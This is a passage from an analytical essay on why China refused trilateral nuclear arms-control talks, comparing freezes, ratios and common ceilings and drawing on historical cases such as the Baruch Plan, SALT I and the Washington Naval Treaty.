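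The objection that limits would freeze China's inferiority is correct for freezes and for equal cuts, whether by percentage or by number. It is also correct for ratio limits. A 5 to 1 limit would have let China nearly double its arsenal while the United States gave up almost half of its own, but it would also have written China's lower rank into a treaty. The objection is wrong about a common ceiling above China's level, which would have bound only the stronger side at first and let China catch up.

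The type of limit also matters to the United States, which is the weaker side in short-range nuclear weapons. In Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues' *Trilateral Arms Control?* (2020), a collection of one American, one Russian and one Chinese view, the American analyst David Santoro puts the numbers at about 230 American weapons and 1,830 Russian ones. If both countries halved these weapons, Russia would still have about eight times as many. Under a common ceiling of 230, Russia would have to give up about 1,600 and the United States none.

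### Why the stronger side dislikes a common ceiling

A common ceiling answers China's objection but leaves the stronger side with two unattractive options. Alexey Arbatov, a Russian former arms negotiator who wrote the Russian chapter in Kühn and colleagues, considers what would happen if China asked for equality in strategic weapons. Setting the ceiling at China's level would mean cutting New START's limits by a factor of seven to ten. Setting it at the American and Russian level would allow the kind of Chinese buildup that Robert Gates described. Arbatov expects Washington and Moscow to refuse both. He also says half a century of American and Soviet experience shows that no party will agree to legalise its own inferiority. If he is right on both points, a simple numerical deal is unlikely.

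In *What's in it for China?*, Perkovich (2019) reports that an unnamed nuclear expert in Beijing told him China should join the talks and propose a ceiling. The United States and Russia would each reduce their totals to 600 warheads, and China would promise to stay below that number. The expert based the figure on an American intelligence forecast that China's arsenal would at least double within a decade. The United States would have had to cut its total by about 90%. Perkovich replied that neither Washington nor Moscow would seriously consider the proposal.

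The freezing objection was therefore strongest against the limits Washington was most likely to offer. The outline it gave Russia in October 2020 was a freeze.

Some proposals seek a compromise by setting different limits for the two sides. Daryl Kimball suggested that China freeze its arsenal for as long as the United States and Russia keep reducing theirs, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. If the American stockpile had fallen by half to 1,900 while China stayed at 320, the ratio of American to Chinese weapons would have dropped from 12 to 6. China would still have been behind, but every American cut would have improved its position. Santoro proposes that the United States and Russia reduce their arsenals to an agreed level, and that China promise not to exceed that level or deploy its weapons. All three countries would share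 the ceiling, but the ban on deployment would apply only to China.

The gap may also be the wrong thing to measure. Li Bin (2020), in *The Revival of Nuclear Competition in an Altered Geopolitical Context*, writes that China's first leaders thought a small retaliatory force could deter a nuclear superpower, even if the enemy destroyed most of China's warheads on the ground or intercepted them. On this view, the size of W matters more than how it compares with S. Arbatov thinks the United States might be able to destroy 90% of the Chinese nuclear forces it has identified. If that share held for the whole arsenal, 32 of 320 warheads would survive, but only 16 of 160. Halving the American arsenal as well might help China a little, though the United States would still have 18 warheads for every Chinese one. Cutting both arsenals by 50% could therefore weaken China's deterrent, even though it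 keeps the ratio the same and halves the difference.

### Which weapons count

The calculations so far depend on everyone agreeing which warheads to count. New START's rules would have counted almost none of China's weapons. China was thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles, so the missiles would have counted as carrying none. Its 20 nuclear-capable bombers would have counted as one warhead each, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States reported 1,365 deployed warheads under the same rules, about 68 times China's total of 20.

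The effect of this count on China would have depended on the type of limit. A freeze on deployed warheads would have held China at 20 and stopped it from putting more warheads on its missiles in peacetime, while the United States kept 1,365. That is far harsher than a freeze on total inventories. A common ceiling of 1,550 would have let China deploy another 1,530 warheads, more than four times as many as it owned.

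New START's ceiling, though generous to China, would still have left it at a disadvantage because the treaty did not limit stored warheads. The United States had about 2,050 of them in January 2020 and could have loaded some back onto missiles if the treaty collapsed. China could also have built a reserve under the treaty, but it would have had to make the warheads first.

This helps explain why Li, in an interview with the Arms Control Association, said that China should consider joining a trilateral treaty if it counted total arsenals instead of deployed weapons. He argued that such a treaty would show the strong commitment to disarmament that China expects from the United States and Russia. A total count would include all of China's weapons, but it would also include the American reserve. Wu likewise wanted further American and Russian reductions to cover every type of warhead, deployed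 or not.

The Trump administration also wanted to cover all warheads, so it agreed with Li on what to count. But Li's condition, as the association reports it, does not specify which type of limit should apply to the total. A freeze on total warheads would have fixed the US stockpile at 12 times China's. A common ceiling of 1,550 would have forced the United States to cut its stockpile by 59% and let China expand its own nearly fivefold. Li was speaking as an academic, and China's government did not adopt his condition.

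Fu's offer to join once the United States came down to "the Chinese level" was ambiguous in the same way. Savelyev (2020), in *China and Nuclear Arms Control*, points out that Beijing has never said what that level is or which weapons it covers. He estimates that the United States and Russia would have to cut by 65% to 75% if only their deployed strategic warheads counted, and by at least 90% if all their warheads did. The lower estimate compares American and Russian deployed warheads with China's whole arsenal, but the Chinese level was close to zero if only China's deployed warheads were counted too.

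### Missiles and launchers

Which side is weaker can even depend on which missiles a limit covers. China never joined the INF Treaty and built many of the ground-launched missiles that the treaty banned, most of them with conventional warheads. Tong Zhao, who wrote the Chinese chapter in Kühn and colleagues, gives most of the estimates below. The first two rows repeat the warhead counts for comparison.

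| What the treaty counts (2019–2020) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 5,800 | 320 |
| Deployed warheads under New START rules | 1,365 | about 20 |
| Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | none | 1,250–2,650 |
| Ground- and air-launched missiles of that range | 2,000 or more expected soon | slightly more than 1,250–2,650 |
| Sea-launched missiles of that range | up to 6,000 or more | hundreds or fewer |
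| Long-range launchers, heavy bombers and ground launchers for medium-range ballistic missiles | 668 | 662 |

China is the stronger side in ground-launched missiles of this range, so it has reason to dislike a low common ceiling. Arbatov says that if such a ceiling applied to these missiles alone, China "would lose a lot in exchange for nothing". Each country has an interest in counting the weapons in which it is behind, and Arbatov expects China to ask to include sea-launched cruise missiles, which would make the United States the stronger side again.

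Tong Zhao counted launchers, shown in the last row, to find a category in which the two countries were already roughly equal. A common ceiling on launchers would require no immediate cuts from either country and would give China equal status. His Chinese total includes 24 launch tubes on two submarines that had yet to enter service, but the numbers are close even without them. Equal numbers of launchers would not mean equal nuclear forces, however, because the American launchers and bombers carried about two warheads each under New START's rules, and many of the Chinese launchers were for missiles that could not reach the American mainland.

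Arbatov also sketches a common ceiling of 2,000 warheads for all three countries, covering long-range weapons together with ground-launched missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Each country would choose its own mix. China could expand its long-range force, which he puts at about 150 warheads, but would have to reduce the shorter-range missiles that worry Washington. To prevent a rapid Chinese buildup, he would add a lower ceiling of 500 to 600 on long-range missiles and bombers. He admits that a warhead limit above New START's 1,550 would look like a step backwards for disarmament.

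Tong Zhao would go further and put missile defenses under the same ceiling. If it takes four interceptors to stop one missile, a country at its limit that added 400 interceptors would have to give up 100 missiles. Such a rule would account for the fact that a side can fall behind without losing any warheads if its rival gets better at shooting them down.

The right category can also change over time. By January 2026 China had more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, according to Kristensen and Korda, although it still had far fewer warheads. A freeze on those launchers would now preserve a Chinese lead.

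### The cost of forgone growth

The calculations above start from what each side has when a limit takes effect, but a limit also takes away what a side would have built later. If a country expects to have G warheads at some future date and a treaty allows it L, the treaty reduces its future arsenal by G − L warheads, or by nothing if L is larger. A freeze therefore takes nothing from a country that isn't planning to expand its arsenal.

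A freeze in January 2020 would not have constrained the United States over the next six years, because its stockpile fell from about 3,800 to 3,700 anyway. China's rose from 320 to about 620, so the same freeze would have kept it from adding 300 warheads, nearly half its current stockpile. The next table extends the calculation using the Pentagon's forecast of 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 and the projected maximum of 1,500 by 2035 that Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

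| Limit from January 2020 on all warheads | Chinese warheads forgone by 2026 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 320 | 300 | 680 | 1,180 |
| Common ceiling of 600 | 20 | 400 | 900 |
| Common ceiling of 1,550 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 600 limit that the Beijing expert suggested in 2019 would already restrain China. A ceiling of 1,550 might not restrain it even in 2035. The later columns are quite uncertain. Breaking Defense described growth of about 100 warheads a year since 2023, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that China added only about 20 during 2025. China would now need to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030.

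Giving up growth is a loss only for a country that wants to grow. Li wrote in 2020 that there was no chance of China building up to the American or Russian level, and Fu denied that China wanted to catch up. If China had really meant to stay near 320 warheads, a freeze would have done little to limit its arsenal, though it might still have affected its status. The buildup since then suggests that Beijing valued the option to grow highly, but it does not show that China had already decided on this growth when it refused. China may have sped up partly because it feared American missile defenses or expected the remaining treaties to collapse.

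A treaty that stopped China from expanding its arsenal would also have stopped the United States from expanding its own, and China should count that as a gain. In 2020 this gain probably looked small, because the United States was not adding to its stockpile and was still under New START. It is larger now that the United States can legally load its stored warheads back onto missiles. In Kühn and colleagues, Tong Zhao makes the related argument that the end of limits on the two larger arsenals would harm China's security and could drag it into a three-way arms competition. He also warned that the Chinese economy was slowing and that China could not count on having as much to spend on weapons as before. A country that overestimates its future growth will also overestimate how much it would give up by accepting a freeze.

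A weaker side that is growing quickly can get better terms from a freeze by waiting. A freeze in 2020 would have fixed the ratio of American to Chinese stockpiles at 12 to 1. A freeze in 2026 would fix it at 6 to 1, and if China reached 1,500 warheads while the American stockpile stayed the same, the ratio would be about 2.5 to 1. China would therefore have had a reason to delay a freeze even if it did not mind being behind, as long as it expected the United States not to build up in response.

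## Other explanations for the refusal

Chinese officials nearly always cited the size of the arsenals as their reason for refusing, but that does not explain why China also avoided talks about reducing nuclear risks. Scholars, many of them Chinese, have proposed other causes, which have different implications for AI. If China objected mainly to inspectors, it might accept a limit on AI that outsiders can check from a distance. A better-designed limit would help much less if China distrusts whatever Washington proposes.

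### Secrecy and inspections

A state with few nuclear weapons gets some protection when its enemies don't know exactly how many it has. Suppose an attacker has found 300 warheads and expects to destroy all of them. If ten more might exist elsewhere, attacking puts up to ten of the attacker's own cities at risk. Inspections that confirmed a total of 300 would remove the doubt. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, calls this protection "quantitative ambiguity". After China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, its arsenal was so small that it had little else to rely on.

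*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a general theory of this problem. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals spend heavily on weapons to reach a balance of power that they could have agreed on for nothing. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. A state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors may also learn where its weapons are and how to attack them.

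In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other monitors it. Under a deal, the first state does not arm, and the second gives it a better share of whatever they dispute. Monitoring deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the next round's payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, if λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and δ is 0.99, monitoring has to catch about 11%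 of unsuccessful attempts in each round when G is 30, and about 44% when G is 60.

Closer monitoring also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war. With enough access, that state would gain more by attacking, or by arming to exploit the weaknesses it has seen, than by keeping the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely grant enough access to deter cheating. If inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because both sides would save the cost of arming.

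Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Talks on the INF Treaty stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections "anytime anywhere". They succeeded after the United States asked for access to only one missile factory and devised a sensor that could recognise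 a banned missile without revealing the design of others.

Britain is the nearest parallel to China, since each wanted to keep its own weakness secret. Coe and Vaynman did not study China, but it has several features they expect to make inspection dangerous, including a closed government and weapons on military bases. Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in 2019 that inspections of the American-Russian kind would undermine a deterrent that depends on concealment and mobility. Tong Zhao wrote in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation* (2020) that many Chinese experts also doubt that inspections would catch cheating by a technologically superior power.

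Secrecy is less convincing as a reason to refuse every limit. *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu's 2021 study of the Cold War talks, recounts how the Soviet Union gave the United States no data during the negotiations for SALT I, the 1972 agreement on strategic missiles. When an American general produced a map of Soviet missile sites, a Soviet general took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not cleared to see such information. The two countries still reached an agreement and verified it with satellites and other means of their own. Commercial satellites have since revealed the 320 missile silos that China is building, so outsiders could check a limit on silos without entering the country.

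Chinese experts also disagree about how much China needs to hide. The Brookings essay explains that as American detection improved, ambiguity about numbers was no longer enough, so China turned to mobile missiles and submarines. Tong Zhao concluded in 2020 that the survival of China's forces depended less than before on keeping their exact number secret. Wu had gone further in 2019, attributing the secrecy to China's political and cultural traditions rather than its security needs, and in 2021 he suggested that China publish the approximate size of its arsenal. These arguments weaken Fu's claim that the deterrent depended on ambiguous numbers, but China still has a good reason to hide where its mobile missiles are.

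### The build-up

China may also have refused because it intended to build more weapons. A cap would have prevented the buildup, and talks might have forced China to disclose its plans. Billingslea held a similar view in 2020, and the growth of the arsenal since then supports it. In the estimates that Wu cites, China had 240 warheads in 2011, 350 in 2020 and 600 in 2025, so growth rose from about 12 warheads a year to about 50.

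In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is still possible when the weaker side plans a build-up. The stronger side could pay it to give up its plans, and both would save money. But Washington offered China nothing in 2020, so if China wanted to expand its arsenal, it had no reason to join the talks.

It is uncertain when China decided to expand. Jiang (2026), in *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?*, describes the build-up as a response to Trump's first term, when Washington named China a strategic rival, deployed a new low-yield warhead and widened the aims of its missile defenses. Jiang also explains that China chose silos, which American critics consider less useful for survival than submarines, because it could not quickly make its submarines quiet enough, while silos give it time and use up an attacker's weapons. An attacker who assigned two warheads to each of the 320 new silos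 would need 640, more than a third of the number the United States now deploys.

If Jiang is right, the build-up and the refusal had a common cause, and China may have refused in May 2019 without any firm plan to double its arsenal. Tong Zhao notes that China had already declined for two decades to give up the right to produce more material for warheads, because it feared American superiority in space. This shows that China wanted to be free to expand its arsenal, but not that it had decided to do so.

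### Missile defense and conventional strike

The American proposals covered nuclear warheads, but conventional weapons and missile defenses also threaten China's deterrent. The United States could attack Chinese missiles with both nuclear and conventional weapons, then use interceptors against any missiles China launched in return. A small arsenal is especially vulnerable to this combination. If 10% of China's 320 warheads had survived a first strike in 2020, each on its own missile, 128 interceptors could have stopped all 32 at a rate of four per missile. Under the same assumptions, 435 of Russia's 4,350 warheads would have survived, and stopping them would have taken 1,740 interceptors.

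Tong Zhao considers this the main source of China's sense of vulnerability. He argues that modest cuts to the American nuclear arsenal would do little to relieve it, even if China only had to freeze its own arsenal in exchange. On this view, Washington could have offered China a generous ratio or ceiling and still failed, because the limits would not have covered the weapons that make China feel most vulnerable.

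American officials have long said that US homeland missile defense is meant to counter North Korea and Iran. Wu replies that so few Chinese warheads would survive a first strike that even a small system might stop them. The officials' claim has also become harder to believe. Trump said in 2019 that the goal was to destroy any missile launched against the United States "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". The Brookings essay cites the Chinese analyst Guo Xiaobing, who considers Trump's later Golden Dome plan the first strategic missile defense that the United States has publicly aimed at its major rivals.

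Including missile defenses in the talks would have had precedent. Wu describes SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both signed in 1972, as essentially a trade of limits on American defenses for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has since refused to limit its defenses. China could still have pressed its complaint in the strategic security dialogue that Ford proposed in 2019. Jiang writes that China had raised missile defense in unofficial talks for decades without result, which might explain why it expected little from another dialogue.

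### Distrust of arms control

*Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025, *International Security*) offers the most developed alternative explanation. Wu argues that China, as the weaker party in an unequal nuclear relationship, developed its own tradition of arms control, although many scholars treat the theory that grew out of the American-Soviet rivalry as universal. In this tradition, China uses arms control policy to protect its military modernisation, puts developing its forces ahead of reassuring others or reducing risk, and keeps a high level of secrecy.

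In a summary of the article, *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu (2025) traces this tradition to China's early experience. Chinese leaders decided to build the bomb in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. In 1963, before it was finished, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which would have hindered the programme. China refused, tested its first bomb the next year, and called the treaty a "big fraud" when it announced the test, according to Rust (2025) in *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* Later American and Soviet proposals seemed to confirm that the superpowers would restrict testing once they had done enough of it themselves.

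China did sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. By then the United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Wu argues that the ban locked China's programme at a low technical level, particularly in reliability and new warhead designs. He cites the treaty as a reason for Chinese distrust, but it also counts against the idea that China will never accept a limit that preserves its inferiority. The ratio of tests was even worse for China than the ratio of warheads in 2020.

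China once dismissed the superpowers' negotiations as a "two-man comedy act", according to *China enters the arms-control arena*, an article in Arms Control Today. In his chapter for Kühn and colleagues, Tong Zhao reports that most of China's security experts have long seen arms control as a tool for maintaining American hegemony. He adds that American officials reinforce this belief when they present arms control as part of their strategy for competing with China.

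Wu's history of the Cold War talks includes several examples that could support such suspicions. He writes that one purpose of arms control is to limit an opponent while steering the competition towards areas where one is strong. When Richard Nixon's administration was preparing for SALT I, Henry Kissinger added on-site inspections to the more ambitious options so that Moscow would reject those options. Ronald Reagan's first plan for strategic missiles would have required large Soviet cuts while the United States kept modernising. The breakthroughs came after Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions, such as agreeing to leave British and French missiles out of the INF Treaty.

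But Wu thinks the agreements stabilised relations and made both sides more predictable, and he urges China to overcome its "fear and resistance". The Chinese military is not united against arms control either. Ge Jun, an officer and researcher in the People's Liberation Army, favours confidence-building measures with the United States as long as the concessions are roughly equivalent, according to a summary by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

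### Past dealings with Washington

Chinese experts also have specific reasons to doubt American promises that predate the 2020 invitation. In the early 1990s, according to the Brookings essay, China showed American scientists around its nuclear weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated it would host Chinese scientists at its Nevada site in return, but then refused. The two countries' weapons laboratories began an official exchange in the mid-1990s, but it ended after a congressional inquiry, the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In 2018 Washington imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the Chinese military department that supplied much of the expertise for nuclear dialogues.

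This account comes from one side and leaves out the dialogues that China itself broke off or ignored, but it helps explain why Chinese officials assumed the worst in 2020. Tong Zhao adds that China's leaders could not be seen starting talks under American pressure. If he is right, the photograph of empty seats in Vienna made it harder for them to join the talks.

Many Chinese experts also do not treat nuclear weapons as a separate subject. The Brookings essay describes an influential school that thinks stability between countries depends on their whole relationship, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. According to Tong Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Chinese officials were saying by 2024 that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before turning to nuclear issues. American experts, by contrast, tend to argue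 that countries need nuclear talks most when they distrust each other. If Beijing really believes the political relationship must come first, its suspension of talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan looks less like a pretext.

### No Cuban missile crisis

Tong Zhao argues that China underestimates the danger of accidental escalation because it lacks first-hand experience of a serious nuclear crisis. David Santoro, in his chapter for Kühn and colleagues, writes that the United States and the Soviet Union began to take arms control seriously after the crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 frightened them. A hotline between the two capitals followed in 1963, as did the partial test ban, which earlier negotiations had come close to achieving. Zhao also considers China's inexperience in negotiating and carrying out arms control agreements a more basic obstacle than any specific security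 concern.

China has lived through nuclear crises, however. Wu lists American threats during the Korean War and the two Taiwan crises of the 1950s, and a Soviet threat during the 1969 border conflict. In each case China had few or no nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis showed that two states able to destroy each other need measures such as hotlines to avoid stumbling into war. China instead learned that a state unable to retaliate invites threats, which gave it a reason to build more missiles.

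Wu thinks China can learn from the Cold War and the war in Ukraine without going through a crisis itself, and that dialogue helps to spread such lessons. But there has been little official dialogue. The two defense ministries met in Washington in April 2008 to discuss nuclear strategy, and by 2021 they had not held another such meeting.

### Testing the explanations

The table sets out what each explanation predicts and compares it with events up to the Shenzhen summit.

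| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inferiority | China refuses caps until the gap is much smaller, but has no reason to avoid risk talks | It refused caps and avoided most risk talks |
| Secrecy | China refuses inspections but could accept limits that satellites can check | It refused before anyone proposed terms for inspection |
| Build-up | China refuses caps while it is expanding | It refused, and its arsenal about doubled |
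| Missile defense | China negotiates if defenses are on the table | Washington never put them there |
| Distrust of arms control | China avoids both caps and risk talks with Washington, whatever the numbers | Largely true until 2026 |
| No formative crisis | China sees little value in risk talks | Largely true until 2026 |
| American insincerity | China responds better to a more credible offer | It met Biden's officials once, then stopped |
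| Poor political relations | Talks stop and start with the wider relationship | They stopped over Taiwan in 2024; contacts grew in 2026 |

China's build-up had more than halved the ratio of American to Chinese warheads by 2026, but Beijing still gave the same reason for refusing. This weakens the idea that China was only waiting for a better ratio. It does not refute it, because eight to one is still a large gap and the United States had made none of the drastic cuts China asked for. China would also have given this reason if it only wanted time to build more warheads.

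China's avoidance of risk talks is stronger evidence, because neither inferiority nor a planned build-up gives an obvious reason for it. Wu takes it for granted that limits on forces are unrealistic while China is so far behind, and uses the tradition of distrust to explain why China also rejects measures that would not limit its forces. Jiang argues that sharing information is a security risk as long as Washington does not accept that China can retaliate, because Washington could use the information to threaten China or attack its leadership. That is a good explanation for refusing to share information about forces and procedures, but it hardly explains reluctance about a hotline. China might also have feared that risk talks would lead to talks about caps on forces.

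Distrust cannot explain everything either. China signed the test ban and took part in discussions among the P5. CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) disputes the claim that China is "just not interested" in arms control, and finds some progress in the Obama years. Distrust was much the same in November 2026 as in 2020, yet at the Shenzhen summit China agreed to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. Wu had suggested that China might become more open to risk reduction as it grew more confident that its forces would survive an attack, and the agreement is a first sign that he may be right. But relations with Washington had also improved since May, when Trump visited Beijing and the two governments announced a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". Either greater confidence or better relations could have led China to agree.

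Trump has said that China offered to stop its nuclear buildup in return for American cuts. If true, this would support China's stated reason for refusing, because the offer included nothing about missile defense. In 2020, Tong Zhao doubted that such a trade would satisfy Beijing, but he was considering modest cuts, not 2,000 warheads.

The evidence favours the view that China's nuclear inferiority matters in two ways. It gave China a direct reason to reject caps, and over several decades it encouraged the secrecy and distrust that made China avoid other nuclear talks. Most of the rival explanations are not fully independent of the stated one, because a country with 4,000 warheads would have less to fear from inspectors or interceptors and would have faced fewer threats that it could not answer.

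Some of the explanations cannot be separated on present evidence. A state that hides its arsenal because it is small behaves much like one that hides it because it is about to grow. Missile defense could have caused the build-up or provided an excuse for it. Chinese refusals to engage also push the United States to expand its own nuclear forces and missile defenses, according to the May 2026 Foreign Affairs article *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*. Records of what Chinese leaders discussed in 2019 would help, but they are not public. Two offers that the United States has not made could also help to separate the causes. If Washington proposed a common ceiling well above China's level, verified by satellite, China could no longer justify a refusal by pointing to its smaller arsenal or to inspections. If Washington offered to limit its missile defenses and China still refused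 to take part, missile defense would be a much weaker explanation.

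## Weaker powers that accepted limits and weaker powers that refused

China's refusal is a single case, and several explanations fit it about equally well. Some weaker powers facing similar choices have signed. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five the United States could have. In 1996 China itself signed a ban on nuclear tests, although it had carried out 45 and the United States more than a thousand. Being behind is therefore not enough to make a state refuse limits.

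### The Soviet Union's two refusals

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The United States then had about nine bombs and the Soviet Union had none. The Baruch Plan set the same final limit of zero for every country, but the United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to shield a violator from punishment.

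Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out the controls. At the end of December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Moscow's consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

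The Soviet Union refused because of the transition, not the final limit, which would have left the two countries equal. During the transition, the United States would have kept its bombs while inspectors surveyed Soviet mines and factories, and Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they knew how to build a weapon. If the plan had then collapsed, only the Americans could have gone straight back to making bombs. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme in August 1945, so he expected to close the gap without anyone's permission.

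The second offer came in January 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson proposed to the disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear delivery vehicles (long-range missiles and bombers) and defensive systems. The United States had about 830 intercontinental missiles that year and the Soviet Union about 200. Soviet negotiators objected that the proposal would bring in inspectors without removing any weapons.

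The Soviets were right that a freeze would have held them at a disadvantage of four to one, and they kept building instead. In 1968, when Moscow agreed to hold talks on strategic arms, it had about 900 intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054. The Soviet Union took the lead in 1969, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November.

This is the best historical support for the idea that a weaker side refuses limits until it has caught up. It is not conclusive, because the cost of the arms race and American plans for missile defenses also gave Moscow reasons to talk. The Soviet Union had also accepted a limit while it was behind, signing the partial test ban five months before Johnson's proposal, though that treaty let both countries build as many missiles as they liked.

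### Fewer launchers for the United States

The United States was the weaker side by the measure used in the first SALT agreement on offensive missiles, reached in May 1972. The agreement froze both countries' launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles for five years, at the number they already had or were building. That was 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or about 1.4 Soviet launchers for every American one.

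Washington could accept this because the agreement did not cover heavy bombers and let each side put several warheads on one missile. The United States had about 450 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union about 150. Adding them to the launchers brings the Soviet-to-American ratio down to less than 1.2 to 1. The United States had been putting several warheads on one missile since 1970, while the Soviet Union had not yet tested the technology, and the American force carried more than twice as many warheads.

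The freeze also restricted the United States very little, because the country had no plans to add missile launchers during those five years. The Soviet Union was adding them quickly, so the American position in launchers would probably have worsened without an agreement.

Even so, many in Congress disliked the unequal numbers. Congress passed Senator Henry Jackson's amendment asking that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. This history qualifies Alexey Arbatov's observation that no party will legalise its own inferiority. The United States did so in one category for five years, while it was ahead in others, and then its legislators insisted on equality.

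### Japan and the battleship ratio

Japan accepted a more clearly inferior position. At the Washington Conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the main naval powers stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years and scrap those under construction. His proposal set the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. The resulting treaty capped the United States and Britain at 525,000 tons each and Japan at 315,000, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

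The Japanese navy had calculated that it needed at least 70% of its opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, close to home. American naval planners had reached much the same figure, so Hughes proposed limiting Japan to 60%, as Nakatani explains in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Both navies thought the treaty would leave Japan too weak to win. Yet 70% of the American cap would have given Japan only 52,500 more tons than it got (367,500 instead of 315,000), or one and a half ships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

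Japan's delegates also began by insisting that their existing fleet was 70.5% as strong as the American one. By that count, the terms they accepted were worse for Japan than a freeze would have been.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, overruled the naval officers who protested. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford the race. He also obtained Article XIX of the treaty, which barred the United States, Britain and Japan from further fortifying islands they held in much of the Pacific. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes this as a concession made in exchange for Japan's lower ratio.

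The compensation was well chosen. The 70% figure rested on an estimate of how much of its strength an American fleet could use far from home. The United States kept its higher number but gave up new bases in the Philippines and Guam, and without them its fleet would have had more trouble fighting near Japan. That made 60% worth more to Japan than it would otherwise have been.

Japan also had a poor alternative to accepting limits. If the naval race had continued, it might have spent far more and still ended up with less than 60% of the American fleet. Japan and Britain both accepted limits because they feared that American industry would overwhelm them, according to The Diplomat's *Can China Be Compelled Into Arms Control* (2020). At the start of the Washington Conference, Japan's delegates said they wanted to escape "the burden of defense that stifles our industry", as quoted in The National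 Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

The Japanese delegation estimated that the British fleet was 47% stronger than the American one, yet Britain accepted equality in the Washington Naval Treaty. According to 1914-1918-online, Britain feared a race in which the Royal Navy would finish third. It preferred a common ceiling below its existing strength to losing its lead in such a race. The treaty also set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers and other smaller ships, which Britain needed most to protect its long sea routes.

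*The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how officers, especially on the Naval General Staff, increasingly opposed the navy ministry's policy of limitation after Japan accepted the treaty. The powers meanwhile began to compete in cruisers, and met in London in 1930 to limit those as well. Japan's cabinet had resolved to demand 70% of the American tonnage. Japan obtained about 70% for auxiliary ships as a whole but only 60% for heavy cruisers, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. The chief of the Naval General Staff, Kato Hiroharu, tried to take his objections to the emperor.

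By 1934 the opponents had won. In November Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, called the ratio system inappropriate and proposed "a common upper limit for all navies", according to the press report *No Ratios* (Papers Past). The next month he gave notice that Japan was leaving the treaty. In an accompanying note, he told the secretary of state that Japan's basic policy was to end the ratios and to abolish aggressive warships or limit them as far as possible. The notice, reprinted in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), ended the treaty after 31 December 1936.

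Japan asked to replace a ratio limit with a common ceiling, which would have let it build up to the American level. Its complaint resembled China's in 2020. The ratio had lasted almost fifteen years from signature, a long time for an arms treaty, but the compensation that had satisfied Kato Tomosaburo was not enough for the officers who came after him. A weaker side that accepts a lower rank may keep resenting it and leave the treaty when it feels strong enough.

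### China and the test ban

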